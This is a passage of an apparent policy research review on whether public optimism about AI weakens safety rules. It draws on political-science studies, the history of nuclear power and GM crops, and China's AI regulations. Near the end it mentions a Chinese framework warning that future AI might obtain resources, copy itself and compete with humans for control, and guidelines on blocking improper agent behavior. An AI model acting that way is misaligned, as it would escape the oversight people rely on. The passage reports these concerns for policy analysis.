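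Taken separately, the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy. The table shows the results when Gilens and Page put all three in the same statistical model. Larger numbers mean a stronger relationship with policy.

| Whose preferences | Taken separately | In the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
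| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Once the model included affluent citizens and interest groups, average citizens appeared to have almost no influence. A proposal had about a 30% chance of becoming policy whether few or most average citizens supported it. The chance was 18% when 20% of affluent citizens supported a proposal, and 45% when 80% did. Journalists took this to mean that the United States was an oligarchy.

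If that were right, ordinary Americans' hopes or fears about AI would hardly affect AI policy. But average and affluent citizens agree so often that it is very hard to tell which group the government is responding to. Their support for the 1,779 proposals had a correlation of 0.94 before Gilens and Page corrected for survey errors, and 0.78 afterward.

Bashir (2015) tested whether the method could handle this by running it on simulated data in which average citizens had a little over half as much influence as affluent ones. In more than a fifth of trials, the estimated influence of average citizens was essentially zero.

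Average citizens and the rich were on opposite sides in only 185 of the 1,779 cases, and Bashir also found that average citizens got what they wanted in 47% of those 185. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, reports the matching figure of 53% for the rich. On this evidence, the rich have at most a small advantage when the two groups disagree.

Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where the middle class would want it even if the affluent disagree. Gilens (2015) replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that people can get the policies they want without having caused them. If average citizens get AI safety rules only because richer people want them too, they could lose those rules when richer people change their minds.

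The latest reply is Enns's *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), which mainly criticizes Gilens's practice, in his other work, of looking only at policies on which income groups differed by more than 10 points. Restricting the data this way can create Simpson's paradox, a statistical illusion in which a pattern within each part of the data weakens or reverses when the parts are combined.

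Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that among policies the affluent like more than the poor do, 30% become law when a fifth of the poor support them, and 45% when half do. Among policies the affluent like less than the poor do, 20% become law when half of the poor support them, and 35% when four fifths do. In each set, more support from the poor raises a policy's chances by 15 points. But if we combine the sets, the chances rise only from 30% to 35% as support goes from a fifth to four fifths, so the poor seem to have very little influence.

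Enns concludes that Gilens's data can't show whether policy responds more to one income group than another. He finds that policy reflects the preferences of the public as a whole, even after accounting for what business and other interest groups want.

The statistician Andrew Gelman questions how much this changes. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”?* (2026), he points out that policies were still more likely to become law when the affluent liked them more than other people did, which is close to what most readers had already taken from Gilens. Enns answers that officials don't know the size of such gaps, so something else must explain the pattern. They agree that one can learn nothing about billionaires, who include some of the largest donors to AI super PACs, from a survey of people at the 90th income percentile.

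Governments in other rich democracies may respond no more equally to rich and poor citizens than the US government does. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, a systematic review, found that published studies tend to report smaller gaps in responsiveness between income groups in the United States than elsewhere.

Popular proposals often fail, so broad support for AI testing does not guarantee a testing law. In Bashir's count, changes that at least 80% of average citizens supported became policy only 47% of the time, and changes with the same level of support among the affluent became policy 52% of the time.

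Second, income groups may disagree more about AI than about most other issues. In their survey, Trippenbach and colleagues found that optimism was concentrated among the better off, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that elites had a weaker preference for safety over innovation. If Gilens and Page are right about who influences policy, enthusiasm among the well-off could weaken AI rules even if most other people are worried.

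### What Congress took from public attention to AI

Little of this research covers technology, and the surveys in Gilens and Page's data are too old to include today's AI. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) studied AI directly, using 4,895,518 public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keywords to identify tweets about innovation and the economy, about ethics (including bias, transparency and safety), and about competition with other countries.

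If the public influences what Congress pays attention to, congressional tweets should increase when public tweets do. The table shows how much congressional tweets rose when public tweets rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large increase.

| Subject of the tweets | Increase in congressional tweets, % | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22.4 | Yes |
| Innovation | 20.2 | Yes |
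| Ethics | 13.1 | No |
| Competition | 3.7 | No |

In the other direction, public tweets rose by only 2.4% when Congress tweeted more about AI. A second analysis of whether public tweets came before congressional ones over several weeks had similar results.

Members of Congress seem to have followed the public's interest in AI in general and in its economic promise, but not its interest in ethics. This is some support for the idea that enthusiasm affects policy. However, the result for ethics is uncertain, because with so few congressional tweets to study, Schiff could easily have missed a real effect of 13%.

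Congress also became interested in AI ethics without much prompting from the public. Ethics rose from almost none of its AI tweets at the start of 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, while the share of public tweets about it rose only slightly, to about 8%. This fits the view that officials and organized groups can put safety on the agenda themselves. Congress may have been responding to academics and campaigners, who were already pressing the issue.

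People who post with the hashtag #AI also don't represent the public well, since many of them presumably work in technology or are promoting a product. Schiff measured attention to AI rather than opinions about it, and a senator's tweets may not lead to legislation. He warns that outside events could have caused the public and Congress to take an interest at the same time. The study ends three years before ChatGPT was released, when few voters had any experience of the technology.

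### Messages that change minds but not behavior

For a politician, the more practical question is whether voters will do anything about AI. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested this with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Each person read one of three statements by an imaginary politician, or none. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs from AI and automation, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and the balanced one combined the two.

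Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The petitions matched the statements, so people could support the technology, protection from it, or both. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition.

| Statement | Change in demand for intervention, points | Change in willingness to sign any petition, points |
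|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The optimistic statement, the closest thing here to a direct test of whether optimism weakens public pressure, slightly reduced both demand for intervention and willingness to act. The pessimistic statement raised demand by more than twice as much, but didn't make people more willing to sign. A politician who frightens voters about AI may therefore persuade them that intervention is needed without gaining any active supporters.

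The optimistic statement changed demand for intervention mainly among people who had been pessimistic about AI, but people with no clear opinion accounted for most of the fall in willingness to sign. This suggests that an optimistic campaign could reduce pressure on officials partly by giving undecided people a reason to stay out of the debate.

Wanting less intervention didn't mean wanting less of every kind of rule. When participants chose from a list of nine policies, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for a group of measures that included stricter regulation of AI and social media, although the evidence for this increase is weak. Perhaps any mention of the subject makes people think something should be done. "Intervention" is also too broad a term to show how optimism affects support for a particular safety measure, and the statements were about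 jobs rather than dangerous models.

Saying one would sign a petition is also much easier than signing it. Only about 3% of the sample went on to sign, and the researchers couldn't match those signatures to the statements people had read. When they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. One short statement has much less influence than years of news and experience, so lasting optimism could have a larger effect than this experiment found.

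Battiston and colleagues think their results help explain why parties had said so little about AI. Politicians gain most from issues that divide voters and bring out supporters, and the statements did neither. That explanation may already be out of date in the United States, where AI has become a much more prominent issue since the experiment.

### Responsiveness without elections

Chinese officials don't face competitive elections, but a local official may lose a promotion if people in the county protest or complain to higher officials. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested whether these risks affect how officials treat ordinary people. They sent online requests for help to the governments of 2,103 Chinese counties and varied the wording at random. The sender threatened collective action in some requests, threatened to report the county to higher officials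 in others, and claimed to be a loyal Communist Party member in a third group. The remaining requests included none of these statements.

The response rates below come from China Data Lab's *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens*.

| Request | Any response, % | Public response, % | Response with detailed information, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 23 | 15 | 13 |
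| Threat of collective action | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| Threat to report to superiors | 30 | 19 | 17 |
| Claim of party loyalty | 26 | 19 | 13 |

Either threat raised the response rate by about a third. The threat of collective action also made officials more likely to answer in public, where other residents could see that the county was dealing with the problem. Chen and colleagues conclude that pressure from above and some forms of pressure from below can make government more responsive.

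This is good evidence that pressure can work without elections, but it has little to do with how China makes AI policy. Answering a message takes a county official a few minutes. National rules on AI involve ministries, large companies and rivalry with the United States, and a county government can't change them. The experiment also measured only whether officials replied, not whether they solved the problem. It took place more than a decade ago, so local officials may now face different incentives.

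The experiment suggests that public feeling could matter in China when it carries a threat of trouble, because that is what officials responded to. Excitement about AI products carries no such threat. If excited people are less likely to complain or protest, the government is freer to do what it already wants, which could mean faster deployment, or strict rules if the leadership wants control over AI. A sudden wave of layoffs could create pressure even if most people still liked the products, because a few thousand angry workers in one city threaten officials more than millions of mildly worried people across the country.

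### When a change in optimism could change policy

Brief excitement about a new model is unlikely to affect AI rules. Page and Shapiro found the closest link between opinion and policy when opinion changed a lot and stayed changed, on issues people cared about. Optimism would probably have to rise for several years, and voters would have to care enough about AI for politicians to notice.

Even then, the effect on any one proposal might be modest. In Gilens and Page's model, each extra percentage point of support among affluent citizens is associated with an increase of about 0.45 points in a proposal's chance of becoming policy. The Annenberg survey suggests that if another half of all Americans became optimists, the share who think the government has done too little on AI would fall by about 12 points. If support for a testing law fell by that much among the affluent, its chance of passing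 would fall by about five points. This estimate is very rough, because it treats a correlation as a cause and assumes that a general wish for more regulation translates directly into support for one law. But it suggests that the public mood would have to change a lot to make a visible difference.

Growing optimism also threatens strict rules more than light ones, as in the example of the two countries. A government with a demanding AI law could face a campaign to weaken it, while the US Congress would probably just feel less urgency about passing new rules.

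The effect also depends on who becomes more optimistic. Officials are more likely to respond to a change among people who vote on the issue, give money or already have officials' attention. Optimism that spreads among people who never thought much about AI may have no effect, unless it stops them from supporting a campaign they would otherwise have joined.

Optimism could have its largest effect before there is anything to vote on. Gilens and Page could study only proposals prominent enough for a pollster to ask about. If a relaxed public gives legislators no reason to draft a law requiring AI testing, researchers will have no failed bill to count.

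## Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops, unlike AI, have been in wide use long enough to show how enthusiasm affects safety rules over several decades. Early supporters promised great benefits from both technologies, which later met fierce opposition in some countries and very little in others.

### A regulator with a technology to promote

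After the Second World War, many American politicians, scientists and journalists expected atomic energy to transform daily life. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, by two historians at the US nuclear regulator (Walker and Wellock, 2010), describes a Newsweek article about a future with atomic cars, power plants for single homes, and tiny generators wired into clothing to keep people cool in summer and warm in winter.

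Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The country had no urgent need for nuclear electricity, but officials wanted to prove that the science behind the bomb had peaceful uses, and they mainly feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead. The Act gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its dangers. Walker and Wellock conclude that a single agency could not do all three properly, and that safety came behind the other two. In 1955 Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, worried that nuclear power would "be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

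These priorities affected how the AEC licensed reactors. A company needed one permit to build a plant and a separate license to run it. To get the building permit, it had to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not put the public at undue risk, but it didn't have to supply final safety data. The AEC would settle the open questions during construction, when the company had already spent a great deal of money and a refusal was presumably much harder. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an experimental design that produces new fuel as it runs, on the shore of Lake Erie. The AEC granted the permit despite reservations from its own panel of outside experts.

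The early history of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the best example of enthusiasm leaving a regulator weak before anything has gone wrong. But the enthusiasm that Walker and Wellock document belonged mostly to leaders. Members of Congress pressed the AEC to move faster, and a bill ordering it to build six pilot plants narrowly failed. Power companies were more hesitant than the government because they knew reactors would be expensive and accidents were possible. Fear of foreign rivals and officials' own aims explain the AEC's behavior at least as well as public optimism does. That optimism may have mattered mainly because it left the agency with few critics.

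Those critics multiplied in the 1960s and attacked the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and the location of plants. By 1974, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that one agency should not both promote the industry and regulate it. President Gerald Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC on October 11, 1974, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started work in January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

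This reform came more than four years before the first famous reactor accident, when most Americans still liked nuclear power. In Harris polls from the mid-1970s, supporters outnumbered opponents by about three to one. A government can therefore strengthen its regulator even when the public favors the technology, provided that organized critics keep up the pressure and the industry's allies can see that the existing regulator is not trusted.

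### Three accidents and American opinion

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The radiation leak was small and killed nobody. The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 was far worse. Gallup asked Americans the same two questions before and after these accidents.

| Share of Americans, % | 1976 | April 1979 | 1980 | 1986, after Chernobyl |
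|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a nuclear plant in their area | 45 | 60 | no figure | 73 |
| Want nuclear operations cut back until stricter rules are in place | 40 | 66 | 55 | 66 |

The second question is especially useful because it is about safeguards and not just the technology. Demand for stricter rules was 26 points higher just after Three Mile Island than in 1976, but it had fallen 11 points by the following year.

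The increase on Gallup's first question probably overstates the effect of the accident. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls, reports that Harris found 56% of Americans against a plant in their community in October 1978, five months before the accident. CBS News and the New York Times asked the question again shortly after the accident and found almost no change. Much of the increase between Gallup's 1976 and 1979 polls therefore probably came before the accident.

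The accident had a clearer effect on Americans' support for building more plants. Before it, supporters led by 26 points in the Harris poll, and just after it they led by one. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August. Opponents moved ahead for a time in the fall, around when a presidential commission published its report on the accident. By January 1980, nine months after the accident, supporters led again by 12 points, about half their original lead.

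Only 15% to 20% of Americans supported closing every nuclear plant permanently. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt to new plants until the safety questions were answered, but no more than 26% objected to new licenses if the government insisted on better safety standards. Many seem to have wanted nuclear power with stricter rules, which fits the view that people can welcome a technology and still want safeguards.

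The NRC responded to the Three Mile Island accident by tightening its requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. But the industry was already in trouble. The sociologist Eugene Rosa pointed out in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001) that nobody had ordered a new American reactor since 1978. Orders stopped before the accident, so the public's reaction to it can't have been the original cause.

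Chernobyl's effect on public opinion is harder to determine. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* reports that 62% of Americans opposed building more plants after the disaster, the first time a majority had done so. In his 2001 article, Rosa wrote that Chernobyl turned public ambivalence into firm opposition. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, Rosa's analysis of 26 years of polls showed that opposition had grown strongly in the early 1980s, much of it in step with the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. Gallup's question about local plants can't resolve the disagreement, because its 1979 and 1986 polls are seven years apart.

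American support for nuclear power fell again after the March 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, from 62% in 2010 to 44% about five years later. Gallup attributes this less to fear of accidents than to cheap oil and gas, which made nuclear power seem unnecessary.

The same accident can also affect public opinion very differently across countries. After Three Mile Island, opposition to nuclear power rose sharply in Canada and Sweden but hardly changed in Japan or West Germany, according to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*. In France, opposition had been declining since 1977 and, if anything, kept falling after the accident, even though 76% of the French considered it serious or catastrophic and only 13% thought France was immune from such an accident.

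### Why Germany closed its reactors and France did not

Germany has twice decided to phase out nuclear power. After the 1998 election, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities on limits that would close the last plant in about 2022. In 2010, Angela Merkel's conservative-led government extended the life of seven reactors by eight years and of the other ten by 14. After the Fukushima accident, according to Clean Energy Wire, the cabinet shut the oldest reactors for three months, proposed closing them permanently, and set 2022 as the end date for the remaining nine. An energy crisis delayed the last closures until April 2023.

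France kept its reactors. In 2015 it passed a law to cut nuclear power's share of its electricity from 75% to 50% by 2025, but the government later decided that the target endangered energy security and returned to building reactors, as Power Technology reports.

Public opinion explains part of the difference. Popular support for nuclear power in Germany had been shrinking for two decades before Fukushima, according to the Environment & Society Portal. The Berlin Policy Journal traces this skepticism to Germany's position as a likely nuclear battlefield in the Cold War and to its closeness to Chernobyl. Yet public skepticism had not stopped Merkel from extending the reactors' lives only months before the disaster. Fukushima probably changed her policy more by making Germans' existing skepticism too politically risky to ignore than by changing their minds.

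In a survey of both countries described in The Conversation's *In France and Germany, politics, not nationality, dictate energy preferences*, people's political identity shaped their views of energy sources more than their nationality did. It therefore matters which parties could turn opposition into policy. Germany's Greens have been an important force since 1983. Greens also joined the French government in 1997, as David Vogel (2003) notes in *The politics of risk regulation in Europe and the United States*, but France remained a nuclear country.

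Institutions and earlier investments probably explain the difference between Germany and France. Germany's proportional elections give a small party its own seats and a chance to bargain over a coalition's program, while French Greens usually depend on a larger ally to win seats. France also had much more to lose from closing its reactors, which supplied about three quarters of its electricity, compared with a little over a fifth in Germany in 2010. The French state also owned most of the company that ran them. When a country adopts a technology enthusiastically for 30 years, it can become too dependent on it to give it up, even if public opinion changes.

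*Why Germany is dumping nuclear power*, a University of Sussex study, casts some doubt on this explanation. It compares Germany with Britain on nine criteria, including energy markets, strength in nuclear engineering, public opinion and social movements. Based on all nine together, Britain should have been the country to move away from nuclear power, but it was Germany that did. Decisions made after an accident can also be temporary. In 2012 Japan's government planned to close all of its reactors by the end of the 2030s, but a new government reversed the plan in 2014.

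### Genetically modified food

Scientists make GM crops by changing a plant's genes directly, for example so that it resists insects or survives weedkiller. The United States and the European Union (EU) both began to regulate these crops before many people had heard of them. American agencies based their rules on the final product rather than the method of making it. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that a GM tomato was as safe as an ordinary one. Later GM foods did not need a full scientific review merely for being genetically modified, and companies had to label them only if the food itself posed a safety problem. The EU regulated the method. Under a directive adopted in 1990, anyone who wanted to test a GM crop outdoors had to assess its environmental risks first, and any member state could object to its sale.

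The two systems diverged much further after 1996, when American soybeans and corn containing unlabeled GM varieties began arriving in Europe. Protests followed, several supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own brands, and from 1998 the EU stopped approving new GM crops for several years. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper that draws on Vogel's work with Diahanna Lynch, reports that the US Department of Agriculture had approved 50 GM crops at that time and the EU had approved nine.

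The paper also gives results from two sets of surveys. The first asked about genetic engineering as a "serious health hazard" and the second about genetic modification as a serious risk in food, so a small change between them is weak evidence that opinion shifted.

| Country | See a serious health hazard, 1995, % | See a serious risk in food, late 1990s, % |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 85 | 65 |
| Austria | 60 | 69 |
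| Germany | 57 | 50 |
| Britain | 39 | 39 |
| United States | 21 | 14 |

Europeans were more worried than Americans both times, as Europe's stricter rules would suggest. But the share of worried people did not generally rise as those rules became stricter. It rose in Austria, fell in Sweden and Germany, and stayed the same in Britain. People seem instead to have felt more strongly and cared more about the issue. Vogel reports that strong opposition to GM food in Britain rose from 29% to 40% between 1996 and 1998.

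American opinion on GM food lacked that intensity, so widespread support for labeling put almost no pressure on officials. In a January 1999 poll for Time, 81% of Americans wanted mandatory labels on GM food. The FDA did not require them, and Congress did not pass a national disclosure law until 2016. In August 1999, only 33% of Americans knew that supermarkets sold GM food, although about 60% of grocery-store food came from GM seeds.

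Commercial interests don't explain why Europe was stricter. EU farmers grew few soybeans, so they gained little from keeping American ones out, and they paid more for animal feed because of the restrictions. Large farm groups in France and Britain wanted to plant GM seeds, and European biotechnology companies opposed the restrictions. Companies also struggled to improve public opinion through advertising. The American seed company Monsanto spent $1.6 million on advertisements in Britain and France in 1998, and the share of British consumers with a negative opinion of GM food rose from 44% to 51% during the campaign.

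### Vogel's explanation

The United States was often the stricter regulator in the 1970s and 1980s, according to AICGS (2013), a research institute on German-American relations. For instance, the country approved new medicines more slowly than Britain or Germany and required catalytic converters on cars long before the EU did. The institute points out that the common assumption that Americans are more willing to take risks can't explain this record.

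In his 2012 book *The Politics of Precaution*, Vogel argues that the two sides traded places around 1990. He summarizes the reasons in The Regulatory Review:

- **Public pressure.** Alarms about unacceptable risks rang more often and more loudly in Europe, while Americans became more satisfied with the rules they had.
- **Leaders' preferences.** Republicans in Congress turned against stricter regulation in the 1990s. In Europe, politicians on the right as well as the left often supported it, and EU leaders linked the growth of the single market to higher standards.
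- **Rules for judging evidence.** American agencies had to support new rules with demanding risk assessments, which guards against restricting something harmless. The EU adopted the precautionary principle, which lets officials act before scientists are certain and so guards against approving something harmful.

Food scandals set off much of the public pressure in Europe. The most important involved BSE, or mad cow disease. British officials insisted for years that infected cattle posed no danger to people, and the European Commission accepted their word. In 1996 the British government announced that ten people had caught a related brain disease, probably from exposure to BSE. About 100 Europeans had died of the disease by the time Vogel wrote his 2003 paper. He argues that the scandal destroyed trust in the officials and scientists who were then vouching for GM food, although BSE had nothing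 to do with GM food.

If he is right, an accident can turn people against a technology that had no part in it. When a government gives false reassurance about one product, the public may not believe what it says about the next. A country's optimism about AI could therefore depend on how honestly its officials handle failures elsewhere, such as in medicine or banking.

A reviewer in LSE's *Book Review* (2012) found Vogel convincing on food scares but was less persuaded that public opinion explains policy in his other cases. The three causes are also hard to separate, because leaders may prefer strict rules out of fear of the public, and the precautionary principle, once it is law, can keep rules strict after the public has lost interest.

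### One hundred risks drawn at random

The most serious challenge to Vogel concerns whether Europe became more cautious at all. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, suspected that earlier writers had reached general conclusions from a handful of well-known examples. They chose their cases by lottery instead:

1. They gathered hundreds of lists of environmental, health and safety risks, mostly from academic research. After merging duplicates and dropping items that were too vague, they had 2,878 risks.
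2. They drew 100 of these at random.
3. For each risk and each year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers separately judged which side had the stricter rules. A year scored +1 if Europe did, −1 if the United States did, and 0 if they were equal or the researchers couldn't tell. The two then settled their disagreements by discussion.
4. They rated their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 3, and calculated a second set of scores in which doubtful judgments counted for less.

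Suppose American rules on a pesticide were stricter from 1970 to 1989 and European rules were stricter from 1990 to 2004. The pesticide would score −1 for 20 years and +1 for 15, giving an average of about −0.14, slightly toward the American side.

Across all 100 risks and 35 years, the average was −0.02, or +0.04 with the confidence ratings. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Individual risks followed many different paths.

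| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Shift toward Europe being stricter | 21 |
| Shift toward the United States being stricter | 14 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Back and forth, or another pattern | 12 |

Only five of the 21 shifts toward Europe were complete reversals of the kind Vogel describes, with the United States stricter at the start and Europe stricter at the end. Between the early 1970s and the early 2000s, the average moved toward Europe by about as much as if three to six of the 100 risks had switched sides.

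The scoring has weaknesses. It measures written rules but not their enforcement. Ties are too common, because the researchers recorded one whenever they couldn't decide, including for 12 risks on which they found no information about regulation. Every risk counts equally, however many people it kills.

Vogel has replied that his argument concerns important risks caused by business. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) answer that businesses cause at least 80 of the 100 risks, and that only 6% of those show a complete reversal. On importance, they point out that after 1990 the United States was stricter on tobacco and fine-particle air pollution, two of the deadliest risks in either book. They also find that it was stricter on BSE, both in its treatment of British beef and in its rules for blood donors. This is awkward for Vogel because Europe's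 BSE scandal is central to his account.

Wiener and colleagues make the stronger case about Europe in general. A forecast that the EU will regulate AI strictly because Europeans are cautious relies on a pattern that barely exists. But Wiener and colleagues didn't measure how worried the public was about each risk, so their scores can't show whether public pressure works. Most of the 100 risks were probably obscure, and Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts that voters have little influence over obscure issues. Vogel could still be right about GM food even if he is wrong about Europe as a whole. A fairer test would randomly sample risks that were once prominent, measure how much people in each place worried about them, and compare the rules that followed.

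Nuclear power and GM crops are famous because the public turned against them. Historians have less reason to write about a popular, lightly regulated technology that never caused a scandal. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) shows that a regulator can neglect safety while its technology is popular, and Three Mile Island shows that an accident can erase supporters' large lead in the polls within weeks, but neither case shows how often this happens.

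## Laws in countries with hopeful or calm publics

In Asia's large economies, greater public enthusiasm for AI does not consistently go with weaker rules. Enthusiasm is highest in China and India, lower in South Korea, and lowest in Japan. China has the most detailed binding rules of the four, South Korea has a general AI law with small fines, India relies mainly on voluntary guidelines, and Japan's AI law carries no penalties.

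Nervousness about AI doesn't predict how strict the laws are either. Japan is the least nervous of the four countries and has the mildest law, but India is by far the most nervous and has no general AI law. China and South Korea are equally nervous and regulate very differently. To see whether public mood had any influence, we need to look at what companies must do in each country and who wanted those requirements.

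### What Chinese law requires of AI companies

China still had no general AI law in November 2026, when officials promised to speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write a separate rule for each technology as problems appear. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also controls what people may publish online.

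| Rule | In force | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public | Use lawful training data, review content, handle complaints, and in many cases pass a security assessment and file with the regulator |
| Labeling measures | September 2025 | Services that generate content and platforms that distribute it | Add visible labels and hidden identifiers, and check for them |
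| Cybersecurity Law amendment, Article 20 | January 2026 | The state | Support AI innovation and strengthen ethics, risk prevention and supervision |
| Ethics review measures | Spring 2026 | Universities, research institutes and companies | Set up ethics committees, and send certain high-risk projects to outside experts |
| Measures on human-like AI services | July 2026 | Providers of AI companions, and app stores | Assess safety before launch, protect children, discourage dependence |

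The generative AI measures require a company to assess a chatbot's security and file details with the regulator before launch if the chatbot could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Most popular chatbots fit that description. Models that a company uses only for its own research are exempt.

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set out how to run such an assessment in a 2024 technical document. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. The list of risks starts with threats to state power and socialist values, and goes on to discrimination, trade secrets and personal rights. The assessment mainly tests a model's answers, and does much less to test whether the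 model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

Under the labeling measures, a service that generates an image or video must mark it visibly and embed an identifier in the file's metadata. When someone uploads the file to a social network, the platform must look for the identifier and tell viewers that AI made the content.

The Cybersecurity Law amendment made AI governance part of a national statute for the first time, but as Legal 500 notes, it didn't create detailed duties for companies. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the Communist Party's cyberspace office and a commission of the national legislature as the main drafters. The cyberspace office invited public comments in September 2022 and again in spring 2025, but only on text that officials had already written.

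The newest rules, which are the most relevant to accidents, cover AI services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual friends and partners. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that a provider must send a safety assessment to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The provider must remind users that they are talking to a machine, and must not aim to make them dependent. If a user seems suicidal, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors may not use virtual partners or virtual family members.

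A provider that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and one that endangers someone's life or health faces up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). Losing access to customers would hurt a large company far more. Regulators can stop a service from registering new users or order it to close, and app stores must refuse to list companion apps that haven't completed the required assessments.

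### How the rules are enforced

In February 2026, Chinese regulators reported that they had penalized 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabeled AI content and other violations, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). The violations included invented stories, false reports of incidents and impersonations of public figures.

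Regulators have also acted against ByteDance, one of China's most powerful technology companies. On April 28 the CAC announced that the company's video editor Jianying, app Maoxiang and website Jimeng AI had failed to label AI content properly. Reuters reports that officials summoned and warned the company's representatives, ordered corrections and penalized those responsible, but gave no details of the penalties. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) adds that the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law as well as the generative AI and labeling measures, which shows that regulators use general laws to enforce narrower AI rules.

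The same month, the CAC began a nationwide campaign against services that had skipped mandatory filing, reviewed content poorly or mishandled training data. In June it opened a website where the public can report violations by AI companies, although the regulator decides which reports to pursue.

So China has enforced its rules. But because the CAC did not publish the penalties against ByteDance, outsiders can't tell whether they were severe enough to deter a company of its size.

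### Protecting users and controlling speech

A count of Chinese AI rules would overstate how much they protect people from harm, because many of them exist to control information. One way to separate the two purposes is to ask whether a government with no interest in censorship would want the same rule. For example, the measures that require companion apps to interrupt long sessions with a reminder also ban content that promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that challenge its own. Such a government might well want the reminders, but it would have no use for the ban.

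Some rules serve both safety and political control. A label on a fake video can protect a pensioner from fraud, and the hidden identifier also helps officials trace a political rumor. The ethics measures are similarly mixed. They require outside expert review for three kinds of project: systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behavior, emotions or health; models that can mobilize public opinion; and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at stake. The first and third are safety measures, while the second is largely about political control. An activity that already has regulatory approval in the relevant area can skip the expert review, according to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026).

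Zhao notes in *China's new AI rules* that the country's earlier regulations dealt mainly with content, algorithms and data, and gave little guidance on autonomous agents or emotional chatbots. The 2026 rules focus more on dependence, manipulation and physical safety. Chinese courts and tribunals also protect people from AI in ways unrelated to censorship. In a recent case described by Legal 500, an employer argued that replacing workers with AI was a change in circumstances that allowed it to dismiss them. The arbitration tribunal disagreed because the employer had chosen to make the change.

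### What China requires against severe risks

Chinese officials have written about extreme risks from AI for several years. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a September 2024 safety framework that warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. An expanded version in 2025 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, and a third version followed in September 2026. But the framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

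The guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and two other bodies issued in May 2026 also don't create a legal duty with a penalty. The Straits Times reports that they "require" developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, but Legal 500 classifies them as a policy document and says that China has no dedicated regulatory rules for agents. Officials can still put pressure on a company that disregards them.

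No Chinese rule yet requires a company to show, before releasing a frontier model, that the model can't escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. The expert ethics review comes closest, but it covers autonomous systems used in dangerous settings, and a general-purpose model still in training may not count as one.

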